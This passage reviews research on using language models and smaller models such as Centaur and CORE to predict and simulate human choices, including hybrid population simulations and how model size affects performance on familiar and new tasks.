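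Simulating a person is harder than predicting one. When Centaur predicts a choice, its input includes the person's actual choices at every earlier step. In a simulation, the input contains Centaur's own earlier choices instead, so one unlikely choice can affect all the later ones. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested this with a task in which the better option becomes the worse one without warning. In some runs, Centaur never changed its choice. Llama without the extra training predicted less accurately, but its switching was closer to what was expected. On a card-sorting task that was not in Psych-101, a specialised model predicted choices more accurately than Centaur, and Centaur kept using outdated rules more than people do.

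In their own earlier simulations, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's runs on the two-step task looked like habit, planning or a mixture of the two, as people's do. In another test, Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy but a computer's with only 35%. Human observers also find the computer harder to predict. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that this means Centaur captures something important about human cognition. That may be true, but one would expect a program trained only on human choices to predict people's moves better than a computer's.

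Hughes reports in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that Live Science asked the Centaur team about Liu and Ding's tests but received no response before publication. The team had already softened one claim in the published paper. Pirolli, Ritter and Stocco (2025) note in *Not Even Wrong* that an earlier draft presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, whereas the Nature version calls only for future work to turn it into a unified theory.

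### A smaller model without a slow process

Two of Centaur's creators, Binz and Schulz, have since built a model called CORE that partly addresses the complaint about theory (*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, 2026). CORE has 452,608 parameters, less than a hundred-thousandth as many as Centaur, and consists of six layers of memory. Each layer compares its input with what its memory retrieves for that input, stores the difference, and gradually forgets. What it stores and forgets depends on the context.

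Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to seven million choices from 137 experiments. It predicted people's choices in held-out sessions better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. The comparison favours CORE because it was fitted to other sessions from all 62 studies, while Centaur was trained on the older Psych-101 dataset, which probably lacks some of them.

When used to simulate people, CORE reproduced 50 of 67 published effects, including all 11 about how people explore unfamiliar options. It did worse where people need knowledge from outside the laboratory, such as the meaning of words, and it did not reproduce the effect of wording on moral dilemmas. It also failed to reproduce the sign of planning in one of three two-step experiments, and the finding that clearer instructions make people plan more.

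CORE predicts a wide range of laboratory choices without a separate slow process or a planning mechanism, which suggests that many such choices can be modelled without representing deliberation. One would expect a second process to help with CORE's failures on planning, and Binz and Schulz suggest adding a planning mechanism. They also concede that CORE's principles are interpretable but its computations are not.

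### Populations with cheap and costly members

Some researchers simulate populations, for example to study how opinions spread online. Traditionally, each person in the simulation follows a simple rule, such as sharing a post if enough friends have shared it. A language model can respond to what the post contains, but running one for every simulated person takes a lot of computation.

*SocioVerse2* (2026) uses language models to control the core users and rules to control ordinary users in a setting that resembles Twitter. If 10,000 users each made 100 decisions and a language model cost a tenth of a cent per decision, using it for everyone would cost $1,000. Using it for 500 core users and rules for the rest would cost about $50.

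This arrangement uses the method that takes less computation for certain people, whereas a two-system model would use it for certain acts. Each simulated user would follow a rule for routine posts and use the language model for unusual ones. The simulation would then need a monitor, like SOFAI's, to recognise the unusual posts, and would save less computation if it used the language model often.

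The loss of realism is harder to calculate than the savings. *SocioVerse2* also replaces the rules in classic simulations with language models and compares the results, but matching the rules doesn't show that the models behave like people. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that simulated people may vary too little, and describes checking such simulations against the real world as a major open question. Realism also depends on which language model is used. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant, reduces the model's resemblance to people.

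*Too Human to Model* (2025) considers a simulation in which people discuss a new product with friends and then decide whether to buy it. If the researcher tells the language model to decide by counting the friends who have bought the product and checking the price, the conversations don't affect the decision, and a rule would do the same job. A language model is worth the extra computation only for decisions that depend on something the rule leaves out.

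### Familiar tasks, new tasks and explanations

Even Centaur is larger than necessary for predicting new people's choices in a familiar task. Oh and Gobet matched their reproduction of Centaur with a model of 0.6 billion parameters, and the eight models they compared most closely all scored between 0.51 and 0.54. A shop that sells the same few products every day may need only Masatlioglu and Vu's formula, if the formula fits the shop's own records.

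Model size matters much more for new tasks. On 18 experiments outside the training data, the same eight models scored between 0.79 and 1.03, and the largest in each family did best. A model with 14 billion parameters and no training on Psych-101 beat 11 of the 14 models that Oh and Gobet had trained on it. Knowledge from general text seems to help with unfamiliar tasks at least as much as training on psychology experiments does. The formula cannot match the models on new tasks because it has no way to turn a description of a new situation into weights.

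Accurate predictions of people's choices can show where an explanation falls short, even though they don't explain the choices themselves. Binz and colleagues demonstrated this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each one positively. They used a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation from the transcripts: people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. This rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5 on a measure where lower is better.

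The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict order of steps with a weighted average of the two considerations. The new rule, which anyone can read, scored 71.7, as good as Centaur. Oh and Gobet recommend using such models in this way, to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, but they trust the estimate only for the kinds of experiment on which the model was trained.
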